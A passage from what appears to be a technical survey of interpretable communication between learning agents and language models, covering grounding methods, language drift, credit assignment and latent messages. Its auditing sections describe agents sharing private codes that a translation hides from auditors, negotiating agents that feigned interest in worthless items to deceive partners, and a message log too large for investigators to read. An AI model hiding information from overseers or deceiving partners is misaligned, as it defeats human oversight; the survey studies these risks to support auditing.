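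The only human information this method uses is a general theory of what languages are like; the colour names served only for comparison. Agents may therefore divide up the colours as speakers of some language do, but an auditor still has to find out which symbol stands for which colour. In a follow-up, *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints* (2022), Tucker, Levy and colleagues report that more pressure for informativeness also helped agents with harder tasks and unfamiliar inputs.

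### Messages that describe what the sender sees

Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, trained messages by reconstruction, without gradients from the receiver. Each agent's own network turns its view of the environment into a list of features. An encoder compresses the features into a short string of discrete symbols, and a decoder tries to recover the features from the string. The added loss is the squared difference between the original and recovered features. The agent broadcasts the string, and the other agents learn from their own rewards how to use it. No agent needs access to another's parameters, so the method suits cases where DIAL can't work.

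The table compares it with agents without a communication channel, agents that learned from reward which messages to send, and agents that also had incentives to signal and listen. In the first task, an agent must tell a partner which kind of object a photograph shows. In the second, two agents must open a red door before a blue one, and in the third, three agents must find a goal. Lin and colleagues trained each version ten times.

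| Messages | Photographs (reward) | Two doors (reward) | Finding a goal (steps, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 169 |
| Learned from reward | 0.10 | 0.17 | 185 |
| Learned from reward, with incentives | 0.14 | 0.73 | 158 |
| Reconstruction | 0.35 | 0.98 | 104 |

Reconstruction performed best in every task, though it earned a reward of only 0.35 out of a possible 1 in the photograph game. When Lin and colleagues also trained the messages on reward, performance got worse in the first two tasks and stayed about the same in the third. They suspect that this extra training signal conflicted with the one for actions. They did not compare reconstruction with a channel that carries the receiver's gradient, so these results show only that reconstruction beats learning messages from reward.

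An auditor gains a decoder for every agent, but each decoder returns a network's features, which someone would still have to translate into a picture or a description. Because each agent trains its own encoder, the same string can mean different things from different agents, so an auditor would need a separate dictionary for each. Lin and colleagues found groups of similar messages that matched recognisable moments, such as the red door opening. They also acknowledge that their agents describe everything they see, relevant or not, and that all the agents share one design.

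### Fewer messages, and tests with people

People who read messages in real time also benefit from getting fewer of them. In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) combined a learned codebook with a gate that decides at every step whether to send a message. They also subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the gap between how often an agent sends messages and a chosen budget. Applying the penalty from the start would make learning unstable, so they first keep the gate open, then reward agents for communicating, and only then apply the budget. They call this scheme Enforcers.

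The agents trained to drive through a junction without seeing one another. The table gives the number of training epochs until they converged and the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over three runs.

| Messages | Easy junction: epochs | Easy: success | Medium junction: epochs | Medium: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, every step | 101 | 99.3% | 675 | 99.7% |
| Codebook, every step | 199 | 99.3% | 927 | 95.9% |
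| Continuous, ordinary gate | 652 | 96.8% | 1,320 | 92.6% |
| Codebook, ordinary gate | 1,262 | 97.7% | 1,518 | 92.0% |
| Codebook, Enforcers | 199 + 35 | 98.3% | 927 + 196 | 94.7% |

At the easy junction, a codebook doubled the training time but did not lower the success rate. At the medium junction, it increased training time by 37% and lowered the success rate by almost 4 percentage points. The budget then added about another fifth to the training time, far less than an ordinary gate. These figures don't include tuning. Karten and colleagues report that the penalty worked only when its settings were within carefully chosen ranges, and that outside them the agents never converged to the budget.

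They then ran two experiments with people. The first used a 9-by-9 grid on which a parent has 20 steps to find a lost child. The child can see its own location and sends one token, which the parent has to interpret. After training, the agents used only nine codebook entries, each for a patch of the grid, and entries for nearby patches tended to be close together. The researchers teamed 76 people with an agent. Half saw the learned tokens, laid out on a plane according to their positions in the codebook. The others saw one-hot tokens in the same layout, with the meanings shuffled. Nobody told the participants what any token meant, and each person played 20 rounds in each role.

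Teams with learned tokens took 12.7 steps on average, compared with 13.6 for the others. The advantage came mainly from rounds in which a person played the child and chose a token to send (13.1 steps against 14.5). When people played the parent and had to interpret a token, the difference was not significant. Karten and colleagues suggest that a person who gets an unhelpful message keeps searching, but an agent does not. The result for parents matters for auditing because an auditor's job is closer to interpreting messages than to choosing them.

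In the second experiment, 126 people each drove one of the cars at the junction while agents sent messages at every step, at about half of the steps, or at about 30% of them. People got through without a crash in 74.6%, 80.1% and 79.1% of rounds, respectively, and they reacted fastest when agents sent messages about half the time. A program translated the messages into warning triangles on the map, so the experiment shows that people can use a moderate number of warnings better than a constant stream, but it did not test whether they understand the tokens.

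### Aligning messages with English sentences

Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, took their reference messages from a language model. Their method, LangGround, works in five steps:

1. Agents run by GPT-4 play the task in text. A rule-based interface turns what each agent sees into English and turns its reply into an action.
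2. The researchers store the message that GPT-4 sent for each combination of observation and action, roughly 1,900 to 2,550 for each task.
3. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector of 256 numbers, the same length as the messages of the agents they want to train.
4. The new agents learn by reinforcement learning. Whenever an agent's observation and action match a stored pair, an added loss compares its message $c$ with the stored vector $c_h$.
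5. To translate a message afterwards, the researchers look up the stored sentence with the most similar vector.

The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda \sum_{t} \sum_{i} \left[ 1 - \cos\!\left(c_t^i, c_h\right) \right],$$

where the cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1 in a task where three predators search a grid for prey, and to 10 in one where three specialists with different wire cutters defuse bombs.

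The main comparison is with IC3Net, which has nearly the same design but no grounding. LangGround did about as well as IC3Net when predators could see the cells around them, and better when they could see only their own cell. It also did better on a larger grid. In the bomb task it finished faster than all the other methods, with less variation between runs. The curves come from only three runs per method. Lin and colleagues' reconstruction method matched LangGround in both versions of the search on the small grid, without using any sentences.

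The learned messages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to GPT-4's messages in the same situations, and their translations had BLEU scores of 0.42 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues assumed that the ungrounded systems' similarity would be no better than chance, so they didn't measure it.

They also removed four prey positions from training. The agents still caught prey at those positions, and the similarity between their messages and GPT-4's was 0.78 to 0.82. But the example translation for prey at (1, 1) reads "Moving up to converge on prey location at (1,0) for capture". The sentence is fluent and close in meaning but names the wrong cell, and its similarity, 0.81, is as high as that of the correct translations. An auditor can't tell from such scores whether a coordinate is right, though it may be the only important word.

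Grounding also depends on how many situations the references cover. On the larger grid, Li and colleagues gave agents references for only some situations and tested their messages in the rest. Similarity fell from 0.67 with 75% coverage to 0.30 with 50% and 0.19 with 25%, and team performance fell too. Grounding therefore extends only a limited way into neighbouring situations.

Li and colleagues used GPT-4 agents instead of people as unfamiliar partners. Each mixed team had two trained agents and one GPT-4 agent. The table gives the average number of steps to finish over 24 episodes, with standard deviations.

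| Team | Search, sees nearby cells | Search, sees own cell only | Bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGround agents only | 4.3 ± 1.2 | 10.9 ± 4.5 | 22.0 ± 4.2 |
| GPT-4 agents only | 6.8 ± 5.2 | 11.6 ± 5.3 | 15.9 ± 3.4 |
| LangGround with GPT-4 | 8.5 ± 5.8 | 15.5 ± 4.8 | 23.2 ± 10.6 |
| Reconstruction with GPT-4 | 10.3 ± 6.5 | 17.5 ± 4.6 | 20.3 ± 9.1 |
| No messages with GPT-4 | 10.6 ± 5.7 | 20.0 ± 0.0 | 32.4 ± 13.5 |

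LangGround did better than ungrounded messages in the search tasks and slightly worse in the bomb task, but the differences are small compared with the spread. Li and colleagues think that in harder tasks the reward shapes the messages more than the sentences do.

Two later papers build on the same idea. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025), agents learn to describe their observations in natural language and interpret such descriptions while learning to act. Toquebiau and colleagues report that these agents outperformed several that invented their own codes and adapted better to new partners. In *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* (2026), Du, Wu and colleagues compress messages into discrete symbols with an autoencoder, then use data from a language model to align the symbols with human concepts.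 They describe performance, efficiency and interpretability as a trilemma, which suggests that they expect grounding to reduce performance or efficiency in at least some cases.

### Meanings that the designer fixes

A designer can also write the vocabulary before training. In the landmark task, a message could have a typed field, `target_colour`, that accepts only red, green or blue. A search team could use predicates, which are statements that are true or false, such as `prey_at(3, 1)`. The agents learn only which messages to send, and the designer needs no extra loss if the vocabulary covers everything that matters for the task.

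Agents given a fixed vocabulary can still assign their own meanings to the words. For example, agents that consistently swap `red` and `blue` still earn the full reward. Tucker and colleagues (2021), who held some codebooks fixed throughout training, point this out and use their 100 labelled examples for this reason. A stricter solution is to have a rule fill in the field from the sender's observation, so that the message is always true and the agent decides only whether to send it. LangGround's text interface does something similar when it fills sentence templates with facts from the game.

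The choice of vocabulary can affect the score. In the photograph game, Tucker and colleagues also tried embeddings they designed by hand, with animals in one group and vehicles in another. Agents with these embeddings chose correctly 80% of the time on familiar classes, compared with 93% for embeddings from a language model and 96% for one-hot symbols. The designed code in the previous section's efficiency experiment lowered the score even more.

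Programs can also make part of the communication readable. *Neurosymbolic Transformers for Multi-Agent Communication* (2021) uses one to decide whose messages an agent receives. The method first trains a transformer in which each agent's attention puts some weight on every other agent's messages. It then searches for a program that imitates these weights as closely as possible. Finally, it replaces the transformer's attention with the program, which selects specific senders, and trains the transformer further to adapt. The program might contain a rule such as "listen to the nearest agent ahead of you", which a person can read and check.

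The transformer still produces the messages as vectors. From the program, an auditor can tell that car 4 received a message from car 2, and why, but not what the message contained. Knowing which cars received messages helps rule out explanations for a car's behavior, since a car that received nothing from car 2 can't have acted on its messages.

### When grounding is free

Li and colleagues conclude that grounding does not compromise performance and speeds up learning. They contrast this with two earlier studies in which adding a reconstruction loss lowered the score, and attribute the difference to their data. GPT-4 played the tasks competently, so its messages give the prey's location and the next move a capable player would make. Training an agent to produce such messages also trains the internal state from which it chooses its actions. In that case the gain comes at least partly from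 GPT-4's skill at the tasks, and Li and colleagues did not test how much agents would gain from copying GPT-4's moves without its messages. GPT-4 teams were also faster than LangGround's in the bomb task, where grounding helped most.

Other results suggest that part of the benefit does not depend on human language. Lin and colleagues' reconstruction loss and the informativeness term in VQ-VIB both made learning easier without any human data. They give the sender a stable target early on, when the receiver does not yet respond to its messages and reward provides little guidance. Grounding is therefore most likely to help when agents struggle to agree on any code. It helps less when a gradient already solves that problem, as in the easier version of the search, where LangGround and IC3Net did about equally well.

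The reference can also leave out what a team needs. Karten and Sycara (2022), in *Intent-Grounded Compositional Communication through Mutual Information in Multi-Agent Teams*, point out that agents often have to coordinate, for example on the order in which they act, as well as describe what they see. A loss that rewards only descriptions does not reward coordination. *On the Role of Emergent Communication for Social Learning* (2023) therefore measures a message's value by what it reveals to the other agents rather than by how well it reproduces the sender's input.

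An example constructed for illustration shows what happens when the reference omits something important. A message consists of one number $m$, and the receiver currently responds best to $t = -1$ for "go left" and $t = +1$ for "go right". The reference sentence in both situations is "moving to the goal", with an embedding of 0. If the sender minimises

$$(m - t)^2 + \lambda m^2,$$

the best message is $m = t / (1 + \lambda)$, which is ±0.5 for $\lambda = 1$ and ±0.09 for $\lambda = 10$. The grounding term makes the message smaller, but the two cases keep opposite signs. A receiver that learns to multiply by 11 recovers the whole instruction. Someone who translates the message by looking up the nearest sentence reads "moving to the goal" both times.

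A fixed vocabulary with only that sentence would have excluded the better code. The receiver would have had to guess, and the score would have fallen. With a continuous message and a soft penalty, the agents keep their score and the auditor loses the information without noticing. LangGround's messages could carry information that the auditor misses in this way. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its sentence has 36% of its squared length perpendicular to the sentence's embedding, and the receiver gets that part too. There is no evidence that LangGround's agents used it, but an unchanged score can't rule it out.

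A direct check would be to replace each message with the embedding of its nearest sentence before delivery. If the score falls, the receiver was relying on something that the translation leaves out. The mixed teams come close to this test, because GPT-4 partners receive only the translated sentences. The mixed teams were slower than teams of LangGround agents in all three tasks, but the partner's behaviour also differed, so the translation may not be the cause.

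## Training agents that talk in natural language

The methods in the previous section make invented messages more like human language. Researchers can also start with agents that have learned to write English by imitating human text, and then train them on a task. People can read these agents' messages from the start, but a task reward alone does not reward the agents for keeping the messages readable.

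### One reward for every word

A language model writes a message by computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary, sampling one, and repeating the process until the message ends. Sampling blocks the receiver's gradient, as it does with any discrete message, so the sender usually learns from the team's reward instead, with each token treated as an action. If the sender has context $o$ and writes tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, the classic policy-gradient update, known as REINFORCE, changes its parameters $\theta$ in the direction

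$$(R - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid o, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

$R$ is the reward and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average of recent rewards. The update makes every token in the message more likely when the reward is above the baseline and less likely when it is below.

This reward signal is coarse. Suppose one agent writes a 100-token message telling another which parts to order. Ninety-nine tokens are fine, but the message asks for 40 parts and the job needs 60, so the order fails and earns a reward of 0. The sender usually gets the number right, so the average reward $b$ is 0.6, and $R - b$ is −0.6 for all 100 tokens.

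| Token | Probability the sender gave it | Credit $R - b$ | Push on the token's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 99 correct tokens | 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.06 |
| The wrong number | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.36 |

The last column multiplies the credit by $1 - p$, the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score. The wrong number gets the largest push because the sender gave it a relatively low probability. But the pushes on the correct tokens add up to −5.94, about 94% of the total.

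The errors cancel over many messages. Suppose the order succeeds whenever the number is right, which happens 60% of the time. A harmless phrase then gets credit of +0.4 in 60% of messages and −0.6 in the other 40%, which averages to zero, while the wrong number gets −0.6 every time. The update is therefore right on average but noisy. After 100 messages, the average credit of a harmless phrase still fluctuates by about 0.05, and reducing this to 0.005 takes 10,000 messages. An error signal from the receiver could single out the number in one message, if the receiver's output depended on the number.

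### Negotiators that learned to say "deal"

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) applied this update to agents that bargain in English. Two players have to divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). The players value the items differently, and neither sees the other's values. A player who got everything would score 10, and both score 0 if they fail to agree. The researchers collected 5,808 dialogues between people and trained a recurrent network to imitate them. The network wrote fluently but gave in too easily.

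A copy of the network then practised against the original and was rewarded for its score. The word at position $t$ in a dialogue of $T$ words received credit $(r - \mu)\gamma^{T-t}$, where $r$ is the score, $\mu$ is the average score so far and $\gamma$ is 0.95. In an average dialogue of about 50 words, the first word gets about 8% of the credit of the last. The credit depends on a word's position but still not on its content.

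To keep the agents' English from degrading, Lewis and colleagues held the practice partner fixed, because updating both agents had led them away from human language, and made one update on the human dialogues after every four reward updates. They also tested a planning method that simulates the rest of the conversation for ten candidate replies and picks the reply with the best expected score. In the table, failed negotiations score 0.

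| Agent | Score against the imitation model | Score against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reward training | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reward training and planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reward training raised the agent's score by 1.7 points against the kind of partner it had practised with but lowered it by 0.4 points against people, who were more willing to walk away. The agents' language changed only a little. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts what people write, rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues note that the rise may reflect different bargaining choices as well as worse English. They give no scores for agents trained without the two precautions, so any loss in task score from the precautions is unknown.

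Even these fluent agents stopped using some words as people do. Those that combined reward training with planning sometimes opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated their human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that such openings usually end the negotiation in the human dialogues, so the agents had learned that the partner rarely argues after them.

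This is a form of language drift, the loss of ordinary meaning or form when a language-speaking agent trains on task reward. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, distinguish three kinds:

- In *structural drift*, the grammar erodes, as when "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?".
- In *semantic drift*, words change their meaning, as when "an old teaching" refers to an old man.
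- In *functional drift*, words lead to unexpected actions, as when an agent agrees to one deal and then carries out another.

### A relay through English

To measure drift, researchers need to know what a message should have said. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) uses a translation task that supplies this. One agent translates a French sentence into English, and a second translates that English into German. The quality of the German measures task success, and the quality of the English measures drift. Both agents first learned to translate using transcribed talks, then trained together on captions from a set of 30,000 images, without seeing the correct English. The first agent's reward was the log-probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence, and the second learned by supervised training.

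The researchers added two terms to the first agent's reward. One was the log-probability of its message under a language model trained on English text, which favours sentences that look like English. The other came from a model that matches captions to images, and it favours sentences that fit the picture. The table gives BLEU scores (word overlap with human translations, out of 100), averaged over three runs for the agents trained on reward.

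| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU (task) |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| First agent frozen, second trained | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Task reward and language model | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| Task reward, language model and images | 24.8 | 28.1 |
| One model translating French directly into German | – | 30.7 |

Training with the task reward alone raised the German score by 8 points and cut the English score by more than half. One English message for "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table" began "a old teaching black watching" and ended by repeating "table" seven times. Another model wrote "punk" instead of "child" in 15 of the 35 sentences whose correct English contained "child", although nothing in its training data linked the two words.

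The remedies raised the task score by 3.6 points over training on the task reward alone. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra terms narrow the search to messages that are fluent and about the right thing, which the second agent can already translate. Freezing the first agent preserved its English completely but scored about 6 points below the best method. A single model with no channel scored 2.7 points above the best method.

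The language model preserves the form of messages much better than their meaning. Agents trained with only the language model term still occasionally swapped the meanings of words, though less often than agents trained without it. Lee and colleagues saw no such cases once they added the images. Using the language model alone could be the most misleading option for an auditor, because a fluent sentence raises no suspicion when one of its nouns has changed meaning.

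### Learning from a teacher that has drifted only a little

Lu and colleagues used the same relay to test a remedy that needs neither images nor a language model. Their method, seeded iterated learning (SIL), repeats a cycle:

1. Copy the current agents, the students, to make teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for a while (4,000 steps in the relay).
3. Have the teacher that writes English translate French sentences, and train the student briefly to imitate its output (200 steps).
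4. Let the student that reads English adapt to the new messages (300 steps), then start again.

The idea comes from research on how human languages evolve. A learner who sees a limited amount of a language picks up its regular patterns more readily than its oddities. A short period of imitation should therefore pass on the teacher's progress at the task and filter out much of its new jargon.

The researchers compared SIL with *supervised self-play*. At every step, this method adds the ordinary translation loss on the original human data, weighted by $\alpha$, to the task loss. All of their agents used straight-through Gumbel-softmax to pass a gradient through the words from receiver to sender. The results are averages over five runs.

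| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU (task) |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 29.4 | 15.7 |
| Sender frozen | 29.4 | 22.0 |
| Task gradient only | 14.5 | 27.1 |
| Task gradient, limited message length | 23.4 | 26.9 |
| Supervised self-play, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 19.2 | 27.4 |
| Supervised self-play, $\alpha = 1$ | 29.7 | 27.4 |
| Supervised self-play, $\alpha = 5$ | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| SIL | 29.4 | 28.3 |

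Agents' language therefore drifts whether they learn from a gradient through the channel or from reward alone. The two studies are loosely comparable because Lee and colleagues also limited message length. Under that limit, agents trained with the gradient gained about 11 points in German and lost 6 in English, while those trained with reward gained 8 and lost 15. The gradient seems to have improved task performance more and caused less drift, but the two groups trained their own models, so other differences may have contributed.

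SIL kept all of the English and scored 1.2 points higher on the task than the gradient alone. Supervised self-play did nearly as well when its weight $\alpha$ was 1, but the English deteriorated at 0.1 and the task score fell by 2.5 points at 5, so designers have to tune the weight. The lengths of SIL's training phases also need tuning. In a toy game, results were poor if the teachers practised too briefly or too long.

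An average BLEU score can be good even when individual messages are nonsense. For "a man in a harness climbing a rock wall", the SIL agent wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". The agent had also done poorly on this sentence before practice, when it wrote "a man named after a rock man". In a test, 22 people who could see the French preferred SIL's English to the agents' English from before practice in 60% of comparisons, but the difference was not statistically significant.

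SIL's protection also lasts only while it is in use. When the researchers stopped SIL partway and continued with ordinary task training, the English score fell sharply while the task score kept rising. An operator who fine-tunes a well-behaved team a little further without SIL can't assume that its messages will keep their meaning.

In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) later found that supervised self-play can collapse late in training and that SIL's agents become worse at predicting human text. They report that combining the two methods reduces both problems in the translation relay.

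### Human data first

In supervised self-play, agents can invent a language and then learn English, or start with English and then practise. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (Lowe, Gupta et al., 2020) compared the two orders in a game of describing objects and a game of picking the right photograph out of ten. Starting with the human data worked better in both. In the object game, agents that did so needed fewer examples to reach 95% accuracy with a partner who spoke the target language. In the photograph game, they were more accurate with the same 10,000 examples.

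Part of the reason is that inventing a language is hard, as the landmark task showed. But Lowe and colleagues also tested ideal invented languages, which had exactly the same structure as the target language but with the words shuffled. A learner trained on 50 of these languages still needed three times as many examples as one trained on 50 agents that had begun with supervision.

A constructed example shows why it can matter whether agents learn from human examples before or after practice. Suppose a listener has invented a language in practice and takes word 0 to mean "red" and word 5 to mean "blue", but word 0 means "blue" in the target language. The human examples include word 0 but not word 5. Learning from them corrects word 0, so both words now mean "blue" and neither means "red". If the listener instead learns from the examples first, it starts practice knowing that word 0 means "blue".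 Practice then pushes it to give word 5 another meaning, because agents score lower when two words mean one colour and none means the other.

This is evidence against letting agents invent an efficient code first and teaching them English later. But the order isn't all that matters. In the photograph game, agents that trained on human data and then only practiced did much worse than agents that alternated between the two. Most rounds of practice lowered accuracy with the target language, but the next round of supervision more than made up for the loss. Freezing the speaker at random intervals helped slightly, though all the alternating schedules performed about equally well. Lowe and colleagues caution that their ranking may not carry over to other tasks.

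### Choosing sentences instead of writing them

The remedies so far let the task change the network that writes the words and then try to limit the damage. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, keep that network out of the task's reach. Their speaker sees two cartoon scenes and has to describe one so that a listener can pick it out. They first train a captioning model, which sees only the target, and freeze it. For each game it writes 20 candidate captions. A second, smaller network sees both scenes and learns from reward which caption to send. One version scores caption $s$ by

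$$p_{\text{task}}(s \mid \text{both scenes}) \times p_{\text{caption}}(s \mid \text{target})^{\lambda},$$

so that $\lambda$ sets how much the choice favours captions that the frozen model finds natural.

This also makes credit assignment much finer. With the vocabulary of about 20,000 tokens that Lee and colleagues used, there are more than $10^{51}$ possible 12-token messages, and the reward for each message is spread over 12 decisions. Here the speaker makes one choice among 20 options, and that choice receives the whole reward.

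Choosing a caption to suit the game can help a human listener without any change to the language. In the harder games, human listeners picked the right scene 81% of the time when a human speaker sent a random human-written caption of the target, and 97% of the time when the speaker could see both scenes and chose the caption accordingly. Lazaridou and colleagues report that their method, which chooses among 20 captions written by a captioning model, outperformed the others they tested with human listeners, including fine-tuning on reward. The method can't help if none of the 20 captions mentions the detail that distinguishes the scenes.

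Even when the writer is frozen, agents that learn together can give its sentences their own meanings, as they can with a fixed vocabulary. For example, they might use a true caption about a bear to signal "the scene with more people in it". A reader would misunderstand this message even though it is correct English and describes the picture accurately. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore also train speakers with a listener that learned from human-written captions and then stays fixed, which they expected to reduce drift.

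### Turning later messages into credit for each token

The networks in these experiments were tiny by current standards; Lee and colleagues' translators had a single recurrent layer of 256 units. Teams of large language models start with much better English, but the training signal is often as coarse as it was in 2017. In GRPO, a common method, the team attempts the same question several times and each attempt is compared with the rest. If four of eight attempts succeed and each agent speaks once per attempt, every token in a successful attempt gets the same credit, about +0.94, and every token in a failed one gets about −0.94.

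Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation*, point out that this ignores information the team has already written down. If one agent makes a mistake, another often says so a few messages later. Their method, OPSD4MAS, uses those later messages to work out which tokens were at fault:

1. The agents, a solver and a verifier, discuss a mathematics problem several times.
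2. For each message, an external language model reads the next few messages and extracts separate facts, such as corrections, warnings and confirmed claims.
3. The same external model labels which attempts followed or violated each fact. The method favours facts that successful attempts followed and failed ones violated.
4. It then removes the remaining facts one at a time to see how each changes the probabilities that the sender assigns to its own tokens. It keeps a fact if the effect is large enough and mostly points the same way as the message's overall credit.
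5. The sender scores its original message twice, once with the surviving facts $F$ in its prompt and once without.

The credit for token $w_t$ is the difference between the two scores:

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid \text{context}, F) - \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid \text{context}).$$

In the parts order example, a later message might include the fact that the job needs 60 parts. With that fact in the prompt, the probability of "40" might fall from 0.4 to 0.02, which gives it a credit of −3.0. A neighbouring word whose probability stays at 0.9 gets a credit of 0. Training adds this signal to the GRPO loss, with a weight that decreases over time. After training, the agents exchange ordinary text and no longer need the facts or the external model.

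Wang and colleagues give examples of facts their filters kept and discarded. One of the kept facts corrected an agent's arithmetic: $13 \times 163$ is 2119, not 2123 (which is $11 \times 193$). The filters discarded a formula that gave the wrong value for the first term of a sequence, and a remark that said only that the work was unfinished.

They trained agents based on Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. The average accuracy of a single attempt was 43.2% for an untrained team, 55.5% after GRPO alone and 64.3% with token-level credit. The largest gain was 20 percentage points in the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts, but that benchmark has 30 questions, so the gain amounts to six. In a comparison on three competition benchmarks, much depended on the filters.

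| Source of token-level credit | Accuracy of a single attempt |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO only) | 49.6% |
| Later messages, unprocessed | 33.2% |
| Extracted facts, no filter | 42.6% |
| Facts filtered by their link to success | 43.0% |
| Facts also filtered by their effect on the message | 64.9% |

Feeding the discussion back unprocessed lowered performance by 16 points, and only the complete method beat GRPO. The teammates' comments evidently mix corrections with mistakes. The last filter matters most, and it relies on the overall reward. In a failed attempt, it mostly keeps facts that make the sender's words less likely and drops those that show the sender was right. The method can therefore find the wrong number in a bad message much more easily than it can credit a good message when the team failed for another reason.

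Wang and colleagues' credit measures what the sender would have written had it known what came later, whether or not the receiver used that part of the message. DIAL instead sends back a gradient based on the receiver's error. Wang and colleagues' method lacks that signal, but its trainer doesn't need a differentiable path between the agents, and the messages stay in words.

Accuracy on mathematics problems doesn't show whether those words keep their ordinary meaning, because the German score in the relay rose while the English collapsed. Some methods for language-model teams include a penalty for departing from a reference model, which resembles the remedies above. Wang and colleagues describe one such method, CoMAS, with the penalty's weight set to zero. Their own method may discourage private jargon indirectly, since an outside model has to understand the messages to extract facts from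 them, but nothing in its loss directly rewards plain English.

### Auditing a log of plain text

An auditor can read a text message without a dictionary, a decoder or access to the network that wrote it. The auditor can also check many claims directly, such as a stated product of 13 and 163. Intervening is easy too, for example by changing "40" to "60" and running the receiver again.

Drift weakens the first of these advantages, but an auditor can test for it by passing the messages to a receiver that never trained with the sender. An independent English–German translator probably would not translate "punk" as the German word for "child". If switching to the new receiver lowers the task score much more on the sender's messages than on human-written English, the original pair probably shared a private code.

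Insincere messages are harder to catch. Some of Lewis and colleagues' negotiating agents feigned interest in items that were worthless to them so they could later "concede" those items in return for what they wanted, though nobody had programmed them to do this. Every message was in ordinary English, and only someone who had the agent's list of item values could tell that its stated interest was false.

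The amount of text can also make messages hard to audit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files within about five days. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. If all three had spent eight hours a day reading, they would have had about seven seconds for each item. They also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of individual agents' work. METR had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents" and estimates that it used about $400,000 in API credits.

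The log was also incomplete. METR says that its data missed a small fraction of the relevant communication, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated were not a faithful record in places. People would understand almost any line of such a log, but they can't read all of it.

Sampling helps only with common problems. If one message in 1,000 matters, an auditor who reads 300 at random has a 74% chance of seeing none that matter, and must read about 3,000 to cut that chance to 5%. Even a large sample of single messages would probably miss a ploy like the negotiators' false concessions, which someone can spot only by reading the whole conversation in order.

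## Continuous messages between language models

Language models use computation both to write a text message and to read it. Liu surveyed 18 systems, covering work up to mid-July 2026, in which agents exchange latent messages instead. This can save time, and it keeps details that are lost when the sender picks a word, such as the other possible words and their probabilities. According to Liu, the approach became practical around 2023–2024, partly because researchers could read and overwrite the internal states of capable open-weight models.

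Hidden states are generally larger messages than embeddings, and KV caches are larger still. Liu cautions that a larger message isn't always more useful, because states that aren't compatible with the receiver's network can make its answers worse.

### What the capacity figures mean

Arguments for latent messages usually compare capacities, which measure how much information a message can store, not how much is used. With a vocabulary of 150,000, a token carries at most $\log_2 150{,}000 \approx 17.2$ bits. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers occupies $4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536$ bits, as much as about 3,800 tokens.

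Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) give a more cautious estimate in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*. They prove, under an assumption about how networks represent concepts, that text needs at least on the order of $d/\log |V|$ tokens to express one latent vector of $d$ numbers, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. For Qwen3-8B, an open model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, they put the advantage at 377 tokens per vector. This figure matches the case where each number can take only three distinguishable values, so that a vector holds $4{,}096 \times \log_2 3 \approx 6{,}500$ bits. Estimates for the same vector are therefore 3,800 tokens or 377, depending on an untested assumption about precision.

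How much a receiver can learn from a message also depends on what it already knows. In the landmark task, the speaker has to name one of three targets, which takes 1.6 bits whether it sends a word or 4,096 numbers. In many language-model teams, every agent gets the same question and runs the same network. If the sender computes its vectors without random sampling, the receiver could in principle compute them itself from the question and the sender's instructions. The vectors can still save it a lot of computation, but they don't contain facts it lacks.

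### CIPHER: a weighted mix of words

Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, studied debates in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. In CIPHER, a model doesn't sample the tokens of its message. At each position it sends the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\bar e_t = \sum_{i=1}^{V} p_i^{(t)}\, e_i.$$

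Suppose a model doing a sum gives "9" a probability of 0.5, "6" a probability of 0.4 and "8" a probability of 0.1. A text message would probably contain "9". With CIPHER, the receiver gets the weighted average of the embeddings, $0.5\,e_9 + 0.4\,e_6 + 0.1\,e_8$, which still includes some of the right answer if "6" is correct. Pham and colleagues show a case in which LLaMA-2-70B wrote "9" instead of "6". When the sender is almost certain, the average is nearly the same as a single embedding, so the message differs from text mainly when the sender is uncertain.

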